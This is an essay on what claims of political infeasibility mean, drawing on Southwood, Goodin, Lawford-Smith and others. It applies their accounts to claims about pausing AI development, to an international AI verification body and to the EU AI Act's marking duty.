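# Impossible or too costly: what claims of infeasibility mean in AI policy

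## What a claim that a policy is infeasible says

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). To assess this claim, readers need to know what "infeasible" adds to "undesirable".

In everyday speech, a policy is feasible if somebody could bring it about, and Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from much the same idea in *Political Feasibility* (2012). Someone who calls a policy infeasible claims that some agent cannot carry it out, and offers that as a reason not to pursue it. In *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (2010), Lawford-Smith lists other words that critics use for the same charge, including "unrealistic", "impractical" and "utopian". She notes that people could once have asked whether ending slavery was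 feasible. We now know it was, because anything that has happened was feasible. She thinks we can only make more or less educated guesses about whether universal nuclear disarmament or an end to factory farming is feasible.

A careful claim that a policy is infeasible is about what somebody is able to do, not about whether the policy is likely or good. Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* that Australia is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu but could do so. He adds that people mistakenly call things infeasible because they expect them not to happen or think them wrong.

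### The parts of an infeasibility claim

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation between agents, actions, outcomes and historical contexts. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes their yes-or-no test, under which an agent X can feasibly act to bring about an outcome O in a context Z only if no hard constraint, meaning a limit that nobody can change, rules the action out. The test can't be applied without X and Z, so "a pause is infeasible" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies who would bring the pause about and in what context.

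In policy disputes, it helps to divide the context further, so that a complete claim has five parts: the agent, the action, the deadline, the means the agent may use, and what the agent must not lose.

Whether a policy is infeasible can depend on who would carry it out. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, compares two agents who might reform American health care. A small group of volunteers with day jobs has far too little money and time, while the President and the members of Congress need only pass a bill and sign it. When a speaker names "the world" or "humanity" as the agent, it may be unclear whether there is an agent at all. Southwood notes that even if each member of a group can do its own part, that does not settle whether the members can work together.

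Whether something is feasible depends partly on the deadline. A person who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently this afternoon, but could after some years of study. Feasibility also depends on the means available. A city council that can only ask drivers to stay out of the centre will probably fail where a council that is allowed to close the streets succeeds. The third condition, what the agent must not lose, is the easiest to leave unstated, since speaker and listener may both take it for granted.

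Suppose a father says he can't get to his daughter's football match on Saturday. In *Infeasibility as a normative argument-stopper*, Southwood and Goodin (2021) imagine him on a yacht in the middle of the Pacific, so he would miss the match whatever he tried. A father with a shift to work might say the same, although he could walk out of the job and be there by kick-off. Southwood and Goodin also describe a father who stays away because he is lazy and selfish. If he says "I can't", the claim is false however it is spelled out, because he would get there if he tried.

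Claims about AI policy need to be separated into parts in the same way. In a typical example, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) concludes that an international institution for verification is "unlikely to happen" if it requires states to share data and possibly lose competitive advantages. The table sets out the parts of this claim beside those of the claims made by the two fathers who have a real obstacle.

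| Part | Father at sea | Father with a shift | Verification institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The father | The father | Rival states |
| Action | Attend the match | Attend the match | Commit to the institution |
| Deadline | Kick-off on Saturday | Kick-off on Saturday | None in the sentence |
| Permitted means | Any | Leaving work | The states' own agreement |
| What must not be lost | Nothing; no sacrifice would help | The job | Exclusive hold on data; competitive advantage |

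Stating the claim in full changes what a critic would have to dispute. The obstacle is willingness, since the Internet Governance Project holds that people already know what needs to be done and that the hard part is getting states to commit. "Unlikely" is a forecast, and reading it as "cannot" makes the claim stronger than it is. The forecast also depends on how much data states must share and what they get in return, so it does not cover an institution that needs less data or gives its members something worth having. The evidence in the passage is the organisation's experience of promoting a neutral international body to attribute cyberattacks. This experience is relevant to how states receive such proposals, but it is a single case, and it tells us less about what states would do if they were more frightened or were offered more in return. Because the forecast has no deadline, no event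 could show it to be wrong.

### Kinds of limit, hard and soft

The word "cannot" also covers different kinds of obstacles. A policy faces a logical limit when it contradicts itself. Lawford-Smith borrows from Gilabert the example of a theory that requires every citizen to receive more than the average national income. However much incomes grow, they cannot all be above the average. A physical limit comes from the laws of nature, which prevent anyone from travelling back in time to stop the Second World War.

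Technical limits depend on what people know how to build. Hamlin's example is space flight, which the laws of physics allowed in the early twentieth century, although no one yet had the means. He makes a similar point about eradicating a disease that has no vaccine. A vaccine may be discoverable, and if so, the present impossibility is a reason to fund research rather than give up on eradication.

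Economists picture an economic limit as a frontier, the outer edge of the set of combinations of goods that a society could produce with a given stock of inputs and set of techniques. The society cannot produce a combination beyond the frontier, and it has spare capacity if it produces one inside it. Hamlin stresses that the things on offer must be possible together. A government may be able to fund either of two programmes but not both. So "we cannot afford it" may mean only that the government cannot afford the policy along with everything else it wants.

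Legal limits are rules that forbid an action or withhold the power to take it. Their strength depends on the place and the agent. Southwood and Goodin contrast Australia's constitution, which is very hard to amend, with the United Kingdom's, which a simple majority in Parliament can change. Within one country, a company must obey a statute that the legislature could repeal. Political limits depend on what voters, officials, parties and other governments will support. Silva thinks that political culture and vested interests block better American health care, and that persuasion and political trades could get around them.

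Gilabert and Lawford-Smith sort all such obstacles into two classes. Hard constraints are limits that nobody can change, such as those of logic and the laws of nature, and one of them is enough to make an outcome infeasible. Soft constraints make success less probable and can change over time. They include economic, institutional and cultural circumstances. In Silva's summary they also include other people's motivation, though not the agent's own. A government may therefore count its rivals' reluctance as an obstacle, but it cannot cite its own reluctance in the same way. (Some philosophers make an exception for an unwillingness so deep that no reward or threat would shift it.)

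Logical and physical limits are hard, and most legal and political ones are soft. Technical and economic limits can be either. The philosopher David Wiens objects to the whole division because money, technology and even motivation are finite, so hard limits lie behind the supposedly soft ones. Silva answers that those limits were always hard, and that their existence does not turn every budget or institution into a hard limit. Needing a larger appropriation does not make a plan impossible, as needing infinite money would. I think calling an obstacle "technical" or "economic" does little by itself to show whether it is hard or soft.

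### Outright and cost-conditional infeasibility

The distinction between hard and soft describes the obstacle, but when judging a policy, it is more important to know whether spending more would help.

A policy is *outright infeasible* when nothing the named agent can do would bring it about in the stated time, however much the agent is willing to sacrifice. Southwood and Goodin give the example of a student who has borrowed your signed first edition of *Middlemarch* and accidentally destroyed it. He can apologise or pay compensation, but he cannot return that copy.

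A policy is *cost-conditionally infeasible* when the agent could bring it about, but only by exceeding an assumed limit on some cost. That limit, the *cost assumption*, may concern money, time, risk, rights or advantage. For example, Southwood suggests that people judge a carbon-neutral economy infeasible because they judge a carbon-neutral economy *without higher petrol prices* infeasible. Even if they are right about that, a carbon-neutral economy with higher petrol prices may still be feasible. Southwood uses the term "substantive slippage" for this error of applying a verdict on one proposal to another that resembles it.

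The two divisions do not coincide, because a soft constraint can make a policy impossible if the deadline is close. Learning Portuguese takes time and effort, but no amount of money will make a beginner fluent by tonight. Similarly, a government that has no vaccine cannot vaccinate its population this week, although it might be able to in three years. Showing that an obstacle is soft therefore does not show that the agent can overcome it in time, and anyone who defends a policy as feasible should also say by when it could be done.

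A cost-conditional claim can be honest and true, and the cost may be an excellent reason to reject the policy. The father with a shift may be right to stay at work. But his reason is the value of the job, so his daughter can fairly ask whether the match is worth more.

### Why infeasibility is powerful in argument

The word "infeasible" gets much of its force from an old principle in moral philosophy, "ought implies can", which says that if a person ought to do something, she is able to do it. Lawford-Smith reverses the principle to get "not-can implies not-ought", which says that if a person cannot do something, it is not the case that she ought to do it. This inference works only if "implies" means strict entailment. It fails if "ought" merely suggests "can", as "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed.

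A critic can use this principle to reject a policy without discussing its benefits. Southwood says that judgments of infeasibility set the agenda, because once we judge a proposal infeasible, we stop considering whether to pursue it. Even people who favour a proposal can judge it infeasible. Southwood and Goodin cite the political theorist Joseph Carens, who argues that justice requires open borders but concedes that they are far from feasible in the foreseeable future. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe describe the same pattern in their conversations about AI with investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community. They write that too many of these people thought it would be great if progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) stopped, but that stopping it was infeasible. Those people then argued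 for something else and chose their words to avoid seeming extreme. The post reports impressions and gives no count. Still, people could do everything it describes without saying who could not stop AGI progress, by when, or with what sacrifices.

Philosophers disagree about whether "ought" implies "feasible". Southwood, in *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible”?*, observes that many of us feel torn about demands that people cannot meet, for instance because of deeply entrenched and objectionable character traits. Such demands can seem unrealistic, but dropping them can seem too lenient. He proposes separating the "ought" we use to decide what to do, which applies only to feasible options, from the "ought" we use to hold people to account, which can also apply to infeasible ones. If a borrower burns your book on purpose, it would be silly for him to plan on returning it, but you may still blame him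 for not doing so. Similarly, infeasibility can rule out a policy today without excusing the people who made it infeasible.

Southwood and Goodin call a claim with this power over deliberation a *normative argument-stopper*, and they define it by two properties.

One is that the claim holds however valuable the policy is. Nobody in their example can run 100 metres in under 10 seconds, even if 10 billion innocent people will die unless someone does. Perhaps someone ought to try, but it cannot be true that she ought to succeed. In this respect, infeasibility is a stronger constraint than a moral right, which even firm believers in rights will usually allow can give way when enough lives are at stake.

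The other property is neutrality, which means that people who disagree about values can still agree, at least in principle, that the policy is infeasible. You and the student may have irreconcilable views on private property and still agree that he cannot return a book that no longer exists. People may still disagree about the facts, but they could resolve that disagreement without first agreeing on values.

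The petrol example has only one of these properties. "We cannot have a carbon-neutral economy without dearer petrol" is a factual statement that people with opposed values could accept. But someone who cares enough about the climate can accept it and reply that petrol should cost more. To block that reply, the critic has to add that dearer petrol is unacceptable, which is a value judgement the two of them may well disagree about.

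## The view that only inability makes a policy infeasible

One way to keep value judgements out of claims of infeasibility is to call a policy infeasible only if the agent could not carry it out. On this view, serious drawbacks do not make a policy infeasible, and in most cases neither does the agent's refusal. The argument for the view starts from cases in which people clearly can do something but won't.

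### The conditional test

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, accept the principle that people ought to do only what is feasible for them, and look for a meaning of "feasible" that makes the principle sensible. Possibility is too weak a test. No law of logic or nature prevents someone with no medical training from operating successfully on a brain, but we would not say that he ought to do it, even if the patient will otherwise die. Likelihood is also the wrong test, because it would excuse people who are merely unwilling. Their example is again a lazy father, who is very unlikely to go to his daughter's game although nothing prevents him.

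Brennan and Southwood arrive at the *conditional test*, under which an outcome is feasible for an agent who would have a reasonable probability of bringing it about if the agent tried.

The conditional test separates the father from the untrained surgeon because it leaves out the chance of trying and counts only the chance of succeeding if one tries. If nobody succeeds without trying, the overall chance that a person will do something is the product of these two chances. Suppose the father has a 1 in 100 chance of trying and a 99 in 100 chance of getting there if he does, while the surgeon is certain to try but has a 1 in 100 chance of success. Each has about a 1 in 100 chance overall, but the father passes the test because he would probably succeed if he tried, and the surgeon does not because he would probably fail.

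Brennan and Southwood apply the test to people and to organisations such as the Australian government, Wal-Mart and the Rotary Club. Southwood later used it to argue that the Australian government could process and resettle refugees in Australia rather than offshore, because it would succeed if it tried, however strongly it is inclined not to try. By the same test, the government could not eradicate recreational drugs, because no attempt would have a reasonable prospect of working.

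### Cannot and will not

The philosopher David Estlund distinguishes what people cannot do from what they will not do. His example, quoted in Carey's *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (2025), is dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy but which you will almost certainly never do. Estlund adds that some of the things morality requires may be like that. In Carey's summary, Estlund counts an action as feasible if the person would tend to succeed on trying *and not giving up*. The condition about not giving up is important for policies that take years, because a government that abandons a reform after a week of bad headlines has not shown that the reform was impossible.

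The main reason to count only inability as infeasibility is that people could otherwise escape a duty by not wanting to perform it. If unwillingness made an action infeasible, and nobody ought to do what is infeasible, then a father too lazy to go to the game would have no duty to go, and becoming lazier would further protect him from criticism.

Unwillingness still matters to policy on this view. Southwood, in *Feasibility as a constraint on ‘ought all-things-considered’*, notes that Estlund treats principles of justice differently from proposals for institutions, such as election procedures or property law. Estlund denies that what people can bring themselves to do limits what justice requires, but he thinks a proposal for an institution is worthless if it ignores how people will tend to behave. A critic may therefore be right to oppose a rule as unwise because people will disobey it, even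 if they are able to obey it.

### Barriers to trying

The obvious objection is that the conditional test ignores whatever keeps the agent from trying. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning in water with harmless jellyfish in it. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the test. But he cannot bring himself to try, and many people think this makes the rescue infeasible for him. Defenders of the test can reply that this intuition is mistaken. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this reply either leaves the problem unsolved or exposes the test to obvious counterexamples elsewhere.

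*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* (Wiens 2012) argues that the conditional test cannot capture some ordinary political uses of "feasible", because it assumes that the political will exists. Among its examples from the news, Nigeria's president, Goodluck Jonathan, said that an African free trade regime was not feasible by 2017, and an economist said that closing American tax loopholes would be more politically feasible than raising taxes on millionaires. Wiens thinks that both remarks probably reflect a lack of political will. He also thinks the test's defenders reason backwards, because they choose a definition that stops people escaping their duties. In his view, they should first work out what feasibility is and then decide how moral theory can use it.

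Southwood and Goodin accept part of this objection. They keep the conditional test and add a requirement about the agent's willingness. Under their *dispositional account*, an outcome is feasible for an agent if and only if the agent meets two conditions:

- **The success condition:** the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed on trying.
- **The reward-or-threat test:** the agent is not "robustly disposed" against trying, which means that the agent would not hold out against every relevant reward and threat.

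They explain the reward-or-threat test with two pianists. Alarice is a world-class performer, but she never plays *Chopsticks*, a tune that beginners learn, because she associates it with an unspeakable childhood experience. She would not try to play it even if someone offered her a magnificent Steinway or threatened to burn the one she owns. Bancroft never plays *Chopsticks* either, but only because he finds it dull, and he would play it for the new Steinway. So playing *Chopsticks* is infeasible for Alarice and feasible for Bancroft, though neither of them is going to play it tomorrow. The offer can be imaginary, since its purpose is to find out what kind of unwillingness a person has.

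This means Phelps's phobia could now make the rescue infeasible, but it concedes only a little to Wiens. An ordinary lack of political will is like Bancroft's boredom, so it still does not make a policy infeasible. Southwood and Goodin accept that departure from everyday speech because they want an account on which infeasibility could be an argument-stopper, settling the matter regardless of what the policy is worth or what the parties value.

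The dispositional account does well here, because people who disagree about the value of a policy can still agree, in principle, on whether an attempt would work and whether anything would induce the agent to make one. A definition that mentioned *unacceptable* costs would bring back the dispute about values. The verdict also holds however much is at stake. Southwood and Goodin suppose that only Alarice's playing could prevent a terrorist attack, and they still think it would be a mistake to advise her that she ought to play. This follows from how they set up the case, because no inducement moves her and preventing an attack is one more inducement.

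### The argument that open borders are feasible

Southwood and Goodin use the account to challenge a familiar dismissal, that open borders are a utopian fantasy. By open borders they mean that a state drops its tests of job skills, language and cultural fit. It could still turn away people with contagious diseases or serious criminal records. One state can do this while others keep their restrictions. Their argument, with its second premise split into two, runs as follows:

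1. Opening its borders is feasible for any state that would probably succeed on trying and is not robustly disposed against trying.
2. Some wealthy western states would probably succeed if they tried.
3. Those states are not robustly disposed against trying.
4. So opening their borders is feasible for some wealthy western states.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 applies the dispositional account to this case, so anyone who rejects that account can reject this premise.

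In defence of premise 2, Southwood and Goodin go through the things that can defeat an agent who is really trying. They find five.

| Obstacle | Everyday example | Why it would not defeat every state |
|---|---|---|
| The task is very hard | Playing Ravel's *Gaspard de la nuit* without a mistake | Repealing restrictions is probably easier than enforcing them |
| Circumstances are bad | Skiing in a severe snowstorm | Most states are not facing a war or natural disaster |
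| The agent lacks competence | A young child tying her shoelaces | Passing laws is a state's everyday business |
| The agent lacks information | Returning a book after forgetting who lent it | A state knows enough to change its own immigration law |
| Others interfere | Writing to a friend whose partner burns the letters | Invasion is very unlikely, and citizens would not block the change everywhere |

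Interference is the most serious of these. Other governments might object, as western European states did in 2015 when they pressed states further east to close their borders to Syrian refugees. Southwood and Goodin suggest that such pressure may make a state less likely to try, without making it likely to fail if it tries. Opposition at home could be more damaging, since voters might elect a new government that restores the restrictions. Southwood and Goodin grant that open borders would be infeasible in a state where this was bound to happen. But their conclusion is only about some states, so a critic would have to show that it would happen in all of them.

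Premise 3 is about the people whose cooperation a state needs, whom Southwood and Goodin call its core constituents. Some are unwilling for *pragmatic* reasons, like a politician who expects to lose her job if she supports open borders. She would support them if that became the only way to keep her job. Southwood and Goodin say that purely pragmatic opponents are by definition open to such a change of mind, because if only self-interest holds them back, a large enough change in their interests will move them.

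*Political* opponents refuse to work with others whose help the policy needs. For example, two communities might have done such terrible things to each other that no reward could make them cooperate. Southwood and Goodin accept that this can happen but think it is extremely rare, because even bitter enemies can usually agree when each stands to gain enough.

*Principled* opponents think that opening the borders would be wrong. They seem the hardest to move, and some may refuse whatever the reward, as a parent might refuse to sacrifice a child. But most principles can be outweighed. Many people who would ordinarily never break an important promise would do so to avoid being paralysed from the neck down. A principled opponent fails the reward-or-threat test only if he thinks that nothing could outweigh the prohibition. Southwood and Goodin allow that some die-hard nationalists may think this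 about borders, but doubt that many others do.

They offer little empirical support for premise 3. They cite a 2020 YouGov poll in which 54 per cent of people in the UK said they would support looser immigration controls for workers who could fill essential roles during the pandemic. They rightly call this a very partial example, since loosening some rules in an emergency is far from opening borders. They also cite surveys that link opposition to immigration in Europe more closely to cultural and national identity than to material interests. If those surveys are right, many opponents have principled reasons, and premise 3 is least secure for people like them. The premise is still plausible, because it has to hold for only some states and because few people would keep to a political principle no matter what they had to give up. But it rests more on a general view of human motivation than on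 evidence about voters.

### Whether a state can try when its members object

A father can try to get to a match by getting out of bed, but it is less clear what it would mean for a state to try to do something that its ministers, officials and voters oppose. Southwood and Goodin say that we should imagine the core constituents having somehow overcome their objections and working together for the policy. Passing the law would then be easy, because the main political difficulty would be gone. We therefore learn little from the success condition about a divided state as it is now, and have to rely almost entirely on the reward-or-threat test.

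On this view, whether a policy is feasible can also depend on who counts as part of the state. If voters are part of it, their opposition is a form of unwillingness that some imaginable reward would probably overcome, so the policy is feasible. If voters are outside it, the same opposition is interference, and the policy is infeasible if they are certain to remove the government and reverse the law.

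Southwood and Goodin can leave this unresolved because they need only some states where the government would get its way. They point out that elected governments usually have the power to pass unpopular laws and face the voters afterwards. Someone asking about a particular country does need to resolve it, and the best way is to name a narrower agent, such as a cabinet with a parliamentary majority, and treat everyone else's reaction as part of the circumstances. Brennan and Southwood similarly warn that people say "we ought to" when they mean that particular others ought to. The feasibility claim must be about the same agent as the "ought".

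A similar problem affects campaigners. Southwood and Goodin consider the objection that open borders are infeasible because nobody could successfully campaign for them. They reply that one capable agent is enough, perhaps a party or a very influential individual, and that a state for which open borders are feasible is highly likely to contain one. This is doubtful, because a state can pass the reward-or-threat test if some *imaginable* reward would win its members over, while a campaigner has only the arguments and rewards that actually exist. If voters would open the borders only for a sum that nobody on earth could pay, and no speech or advertisement would move them, the state would pass the test even though no campaigner could get it to open its borders.

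Southwood and Goodin also say that campaigning can be worthwhile without much hope of success, because it holds rulers to account and because many campaigners together might achieve what none could alone. These are good reasons to campaign, but they do not show that any campaigner would probably win.

### How large the offer or threat may be

The reward-or-threat test is incomplete without a rule for which rewards and threats count. Southwood and Goodin took the idea of robust unwillingness from Zofia Stemplowska, who developed her own theory in *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020). As Carey reports, Stemplowska requires only that the incentive be conceptually possible, even if nobody is able to offer it. Southwood and Goodin likewise leave open how a politician's incentives might change.

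If the test has no upper limit, purely self-interested people can never fail it. No policy would then be infeasible merely because it was against the interests of the people who had to carry it out. Defenders of this view will welcome that result, since "it would be bad for me" sounds like "I won't" rather than "I can't". But it also means that when we learn that a policy is feasible, we learn nothing about whether anyone could get those people to adopt it.

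Limiting which offers count also has drawbacks. If we count only offers that somebody could really make, the test is still factual, but a policy could become feasible because a rich supporter came along, and infeasible again when he lost his money. If we count only reasonable offers, people will disagree about what is reasonable, which brings back the dispute about values. An unlimited test avoids both problems, which is probably the best argument for it, but it classes a great deal as feasible.

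Another difficulty is that a threat large enough to make a state attempt a policy might also make the attempt fail. Southwood and Goodin list war among the circumstances that could defeat a state's attempt, yet the threat of invasion might make a reluctant state try. Similarly, a huge prize might get a nervous pianist on stage and then make her hands shake. Stemplowska's account avoids this problem because it requires a single incentive under which the agent is likely to perform the action successfully. The dispositional account, as Southwood and Goodin state it, lets an agent meet its two conditions in different imagined situations. Anyone who uses it should therefore check that the attempt would still succeed under the pressure needed to bring it about.

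### Whether the account makes too much feasible

Stemplowska thinks that Estlund's version of the conditional test is too permissive, and her account counts fewer actions as feasible. The dispositional account is also stricter than the bare conditional test, since it excludes cases like Alarice's, but it still counts a lot as feasible. Southwood and Goodin believe that a carbon-neutral economy is feasible for at least many states, and that critics often wrongly call other ambitious ideas infeasible too, including global democracy, a basic income and the elimination of misogyny.

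Some of these ideas are much less like open borders than others. A state can open its borders largely by repealing laws and ceasing to enforce them, which is why premise 2 was easy to defend. To eliminate misogyny, a government would have to change how millions of people think and behave in private. That looks more like eradicating recreational drugs, which Southwood judged infeasible for the Australian government however hard it tried. So the open borders argument does not show that every ambitious policy is feasible. Each policy has to meet the success condition separately, and those that depend on widespread changes in behaviour may well not meet it.

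Calling a policy feasible does not mean recommending it, so the test's permissiveness is less worrying than it looks for the policies that pass. Southwood and Goodin hold that a policy must be feasible before it can be a candidate for what we ought to do, and they say explicitly that they have given no reason in favour of open borders. A permissive test lets more policies reach the stage where people discuss their merits, and many of them may deserve to be rejected there. Even Wiens's rival theory, on which feasibility depends on the resources available, including motivation, would not help the critic much here. Southwood and Goodin argue that open borders would be feasible on his view too, even if the policy drew resources away from many other valuable projects.

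Southwood (2022), in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, points out that when we mistakenly judge something infeasible, we stop deliberating about it, so the mistake is especially likely to persist. If we mistakenly judge something feasible, we may waste effort on it, but we keep thinking about it and have a chance to notice the mistake.

### Criticism since 2021

In the same article, Southwood argues that philosophers should reject the main existing accounts of feasibility, including those based on dispositions. This is a significant change of mind for someone who helped to develop both the conditional test and the dispositional account. (There had been earlier warnings. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argued that theories which explain abilities as dispositions share some of the problems of the older conditional analysis.)

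Southwood now starts from the purpose of feasibility claims, which he thinks is to pick out the actions it makes sense to deliberate about. It makes no sense to deliberate about whether to hit the bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded. Even if you did it, your decision would not have settled the outcome in the right way, because you would have failed in nearly every other case where you made the same decision.

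With this change, Southwood gives up a particular definition but keeps much of the inability view, including the distinction between "I won't" and "I can't". He still denies that a high cost or a low probability makes an action infeasible. He imagines being virtually certain that he will never read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a reliable friend has told him he would find them dull. He could still decide to read them.

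Carey objects on different grounds, arguing that feasibility judgements have more than one use. In his view, theories like Estlund's and Stemplowska's are suited to deciding whom to blame, where it is right to disregard mere unwillingness. But people also use feasibility judgements to predict what will happen and to choose between options. A donor choosing between two campaigns, for example, wants to know whether legislators *will* act, not just whether they could. Carey concludes that the inability view is incomplete but does not claim that it is false.

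If he is right, a listener has to find out which kind of judgement a speaker is making. A donor might reasonably act on the Internet Governance Project's forecast that states are unlikely to commit to an international verification body. But to show that commitment is infeasible under the dispositional account, the Project would have to argue either that the states would fail if they tried, or that no gain or danger would persuade enough of their decision-makers to try.

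## The view that unacceptable cost makes a policy infeasible

People often say "we can't" about things they could do, but only with terrible consequences. Defenders of the inability view have to treat this as loose talk. Other philosophers hold that an outcome is feasible for an agent only if the agent can achieve it without unacceptable costs. Southwood and Goodin call this the *cost-based account* and attribute it to Juha Räikkä, Allen Buchanan and David Miller. If it is correct, open borders could be infeasible even for a state that could easily repeal its immigration laws.

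### Three versions of the account

Räikkä's *The Feasibility Condition in Political Theory* (1998) considers the moral cost of replacing present institutions with better ones. Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, reports that Räikkä counts such "moral costs of changeover" as a constraint on feasibility. Räikkä argues that a proposal is feasible only if somebody could implement it successfully, and he does not regard a morally disastrous implementation as a success. Suppose a country would be fairer if every rural family owned an equal share of the farmland, but the government could bring this about only by driving thousands of people off their farms at gunpoint. On Räikkä's view, equal ownership could be infeasible because of what the government would have to do to achieve it.

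Guillery answers that "successful" has two senses. A general who seizes power and keeps it has carried out a successful coup, whatever we think of it morally. Feasibility requires success only in this first sense, where the attempt works and the result lasts. It doesn't require that the result be worth what people suffered for it.

Buchanan's *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) uses a separate term, "moral accessibility", for what Guillery describes as the combined question of feasibility and desirability. This makes it doubtful that Buchanan supports the cost-based account, since he may well agree that a policy can be feasible even if we could achieve it only by unacceptable means.

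Miller's version, in *Justice for Earthlings* (2013), depends on what people are prepared to accept. He writes that the limits of political possibility come partly from "implicit assumptions about what, for us, would count as a tolerable or intolerable outcome". The words "for us" mean that the limits can differ between societies with the same resources and under the same laws of nature.

Southwood divides cost-based accounts into two kinds. On an *objective* account, which he finds in Räikkä and Buchanan, a policy is infeasible if its costs are disproportionate, whatever anyone believes about them. On a *subjective* account, which he finds in Miller, a policy is infeasible if it would require the agent to act against her own fundamental values and convictions. Southwood and Goodin instead describe the subjective kind in terms of what people in a community would generally regard as too costly.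 If a government's values differ from its citizens', a policy can be infeasible on one description of the subjective kind and feasible on the other.

In all these versions, the same fact can make a policy both undesirable and infeasible. When Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", he seems to be giving two reasons against it, but if "infeasible" means "too costly", they may be the same reason.

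### The captain in the storm

The best support for the cost-based account comes from cases in which almost everyone says "can't" about something physically possible. Southwood and Goodin describe a ship caught in a violent storm. It will capsize unless the captain lightens it, and he can do that only by having the passengers thrown overboard. Asked whether it is feasible for the captain to save the ship, many of us would say no. Someone who answered that it is feasible, since the captain need only get rid of the passengers, would seem to have misunderstood the question.

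Now suppose the captain could save the ship by throwing crates of wine overboard instead of people. We would say he could save it. The crates may be no easier to throw than people, so the cost seems to be what changes our answer.

Experiments by the psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman, reported in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017), suggest that this way of thinking is common. The experiments tested whether people's quick, automatic sense of what is possible differs from the answer they reach by reasoning. Participants recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether various ways of dealing with a situation were possible. Some of the actions were ordinary, such as taking a taxi, while others were immoral or irrational. Some participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and others had time to reflect.

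Hurrying participants made no real difference to how they judged ordinary actions. But hurried participants called the immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, according to *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, TheScienceBreaker's summary of the research for general readers. It says that participants who reflected rarely called these actions impossible. That may be an understatement for the immoral actions, since the Harvard Gazette (2017) reported that participants still called about a quarter of them impossible after reflection.

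Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the basic finding in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed the study's plan before they collected their data. They also tested whether a wartime setting changes what people treat as possible.

Cushman told the Harvard Gazette that ordinary people use "possible" to help them decide what to do, whereas a scientist or philosopher uses it to describe the world accurately. Calling immoral and irrational actions impossible saves people time, he said, because they then think only about the rest. This is close to Southwood's recent view that feasibility claims identify the actions worth deliberating about. A defender of the cost-based account could argue that if "possible" serves this purpose, that explains why we use it to rule out actions we would never consider as well as actions we cannot perform.

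However, the experiments also give a reason to distrust these judgements. Participants made fewer of them when they had time to think, as we would expect if they were correcting a mistake. Policymakers usually have more time than the participants who had to answer within 1.5 seconds. The immoral actions in the experiments were also things that would be wrong for an individual to do, which is very different from a policy that is permissible but expensive. The results for irrational actions are somewhat more relevant, since an action may be irrational simply because its drawbacks for the agent outweigh its benefits.

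Southwood reports a more direct test, from unpublished work with the philosopher Matthew Lindauer. They found that people resist calling something feasible when it has serious costs, but making the costs explicit can "cancel" this resistance. In the captain's case, people who at first say he can't save the ship might accept that he can save it by drowning the passengers, though he must not.

Southwood thinks this evidence refutes the cost-based account as a claim about what "feasible" means. If acceptable cost were part of the meaning, mentioning an unacceptable cost should make people more certain that the word doesn't apply. Nobody becomes more willing to call a man a bachelor when told explicitly that he has a wife. A better explanation is that people who hear "Can he save the ship?" assume the question is about acceptable ways of saving it, and drop that assumption when the speaker mentions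 an unacceptable one.

### Cost in legal standards

Legislatures often bring cost into words like "practicable" and "feasible" on purpose, and courts then have to decide how much it counts.

The English Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Mine owners had to keep such roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", and that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. To escape liability, the owner has to show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

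The United States Supreme Court gave cost a smaller role in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v Donovan* (1981), which concerned a limit on cotton dust in textile mills. The dust causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease. Congress had told the government to protect workers from such substances "to the extent feasible". Textile companies argued that the government therefore had to show a reasonable relation between the costs of the limit and its benefits.

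The Court disagreed. It took "feasible" in its dictionary sense of "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. Cost could still matter if it threatened the industry as a whole, but the government had found that the industry could comply and stay profitable.

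The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same equipment. The cost of a ventilation system might be out of all proportion to the illness it would prevent, even though the industry could afford to install it. Installing it would then be feasible on the reasoning in the cotton dust case, but not reasonably practicable under the test in *Edwards*.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act makes cost a factor in technical feasibility but does not define when a cost is too high. Providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limitations of different types of content, the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state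 of the art. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

The sentence that mentions cost is about how good the marking must be, so it does not plainly excuse a provider from marking its output at all. But the mention of cost does make claims about quality ambiguous. A company that says a robust mark is "not technically feasible" may mean that no known mark survives ordinary editing, or that a suitable method exists but costs more than the company thinks it should have to pay. A regulator would need to know which, because only the second claim depends on the company's finances.

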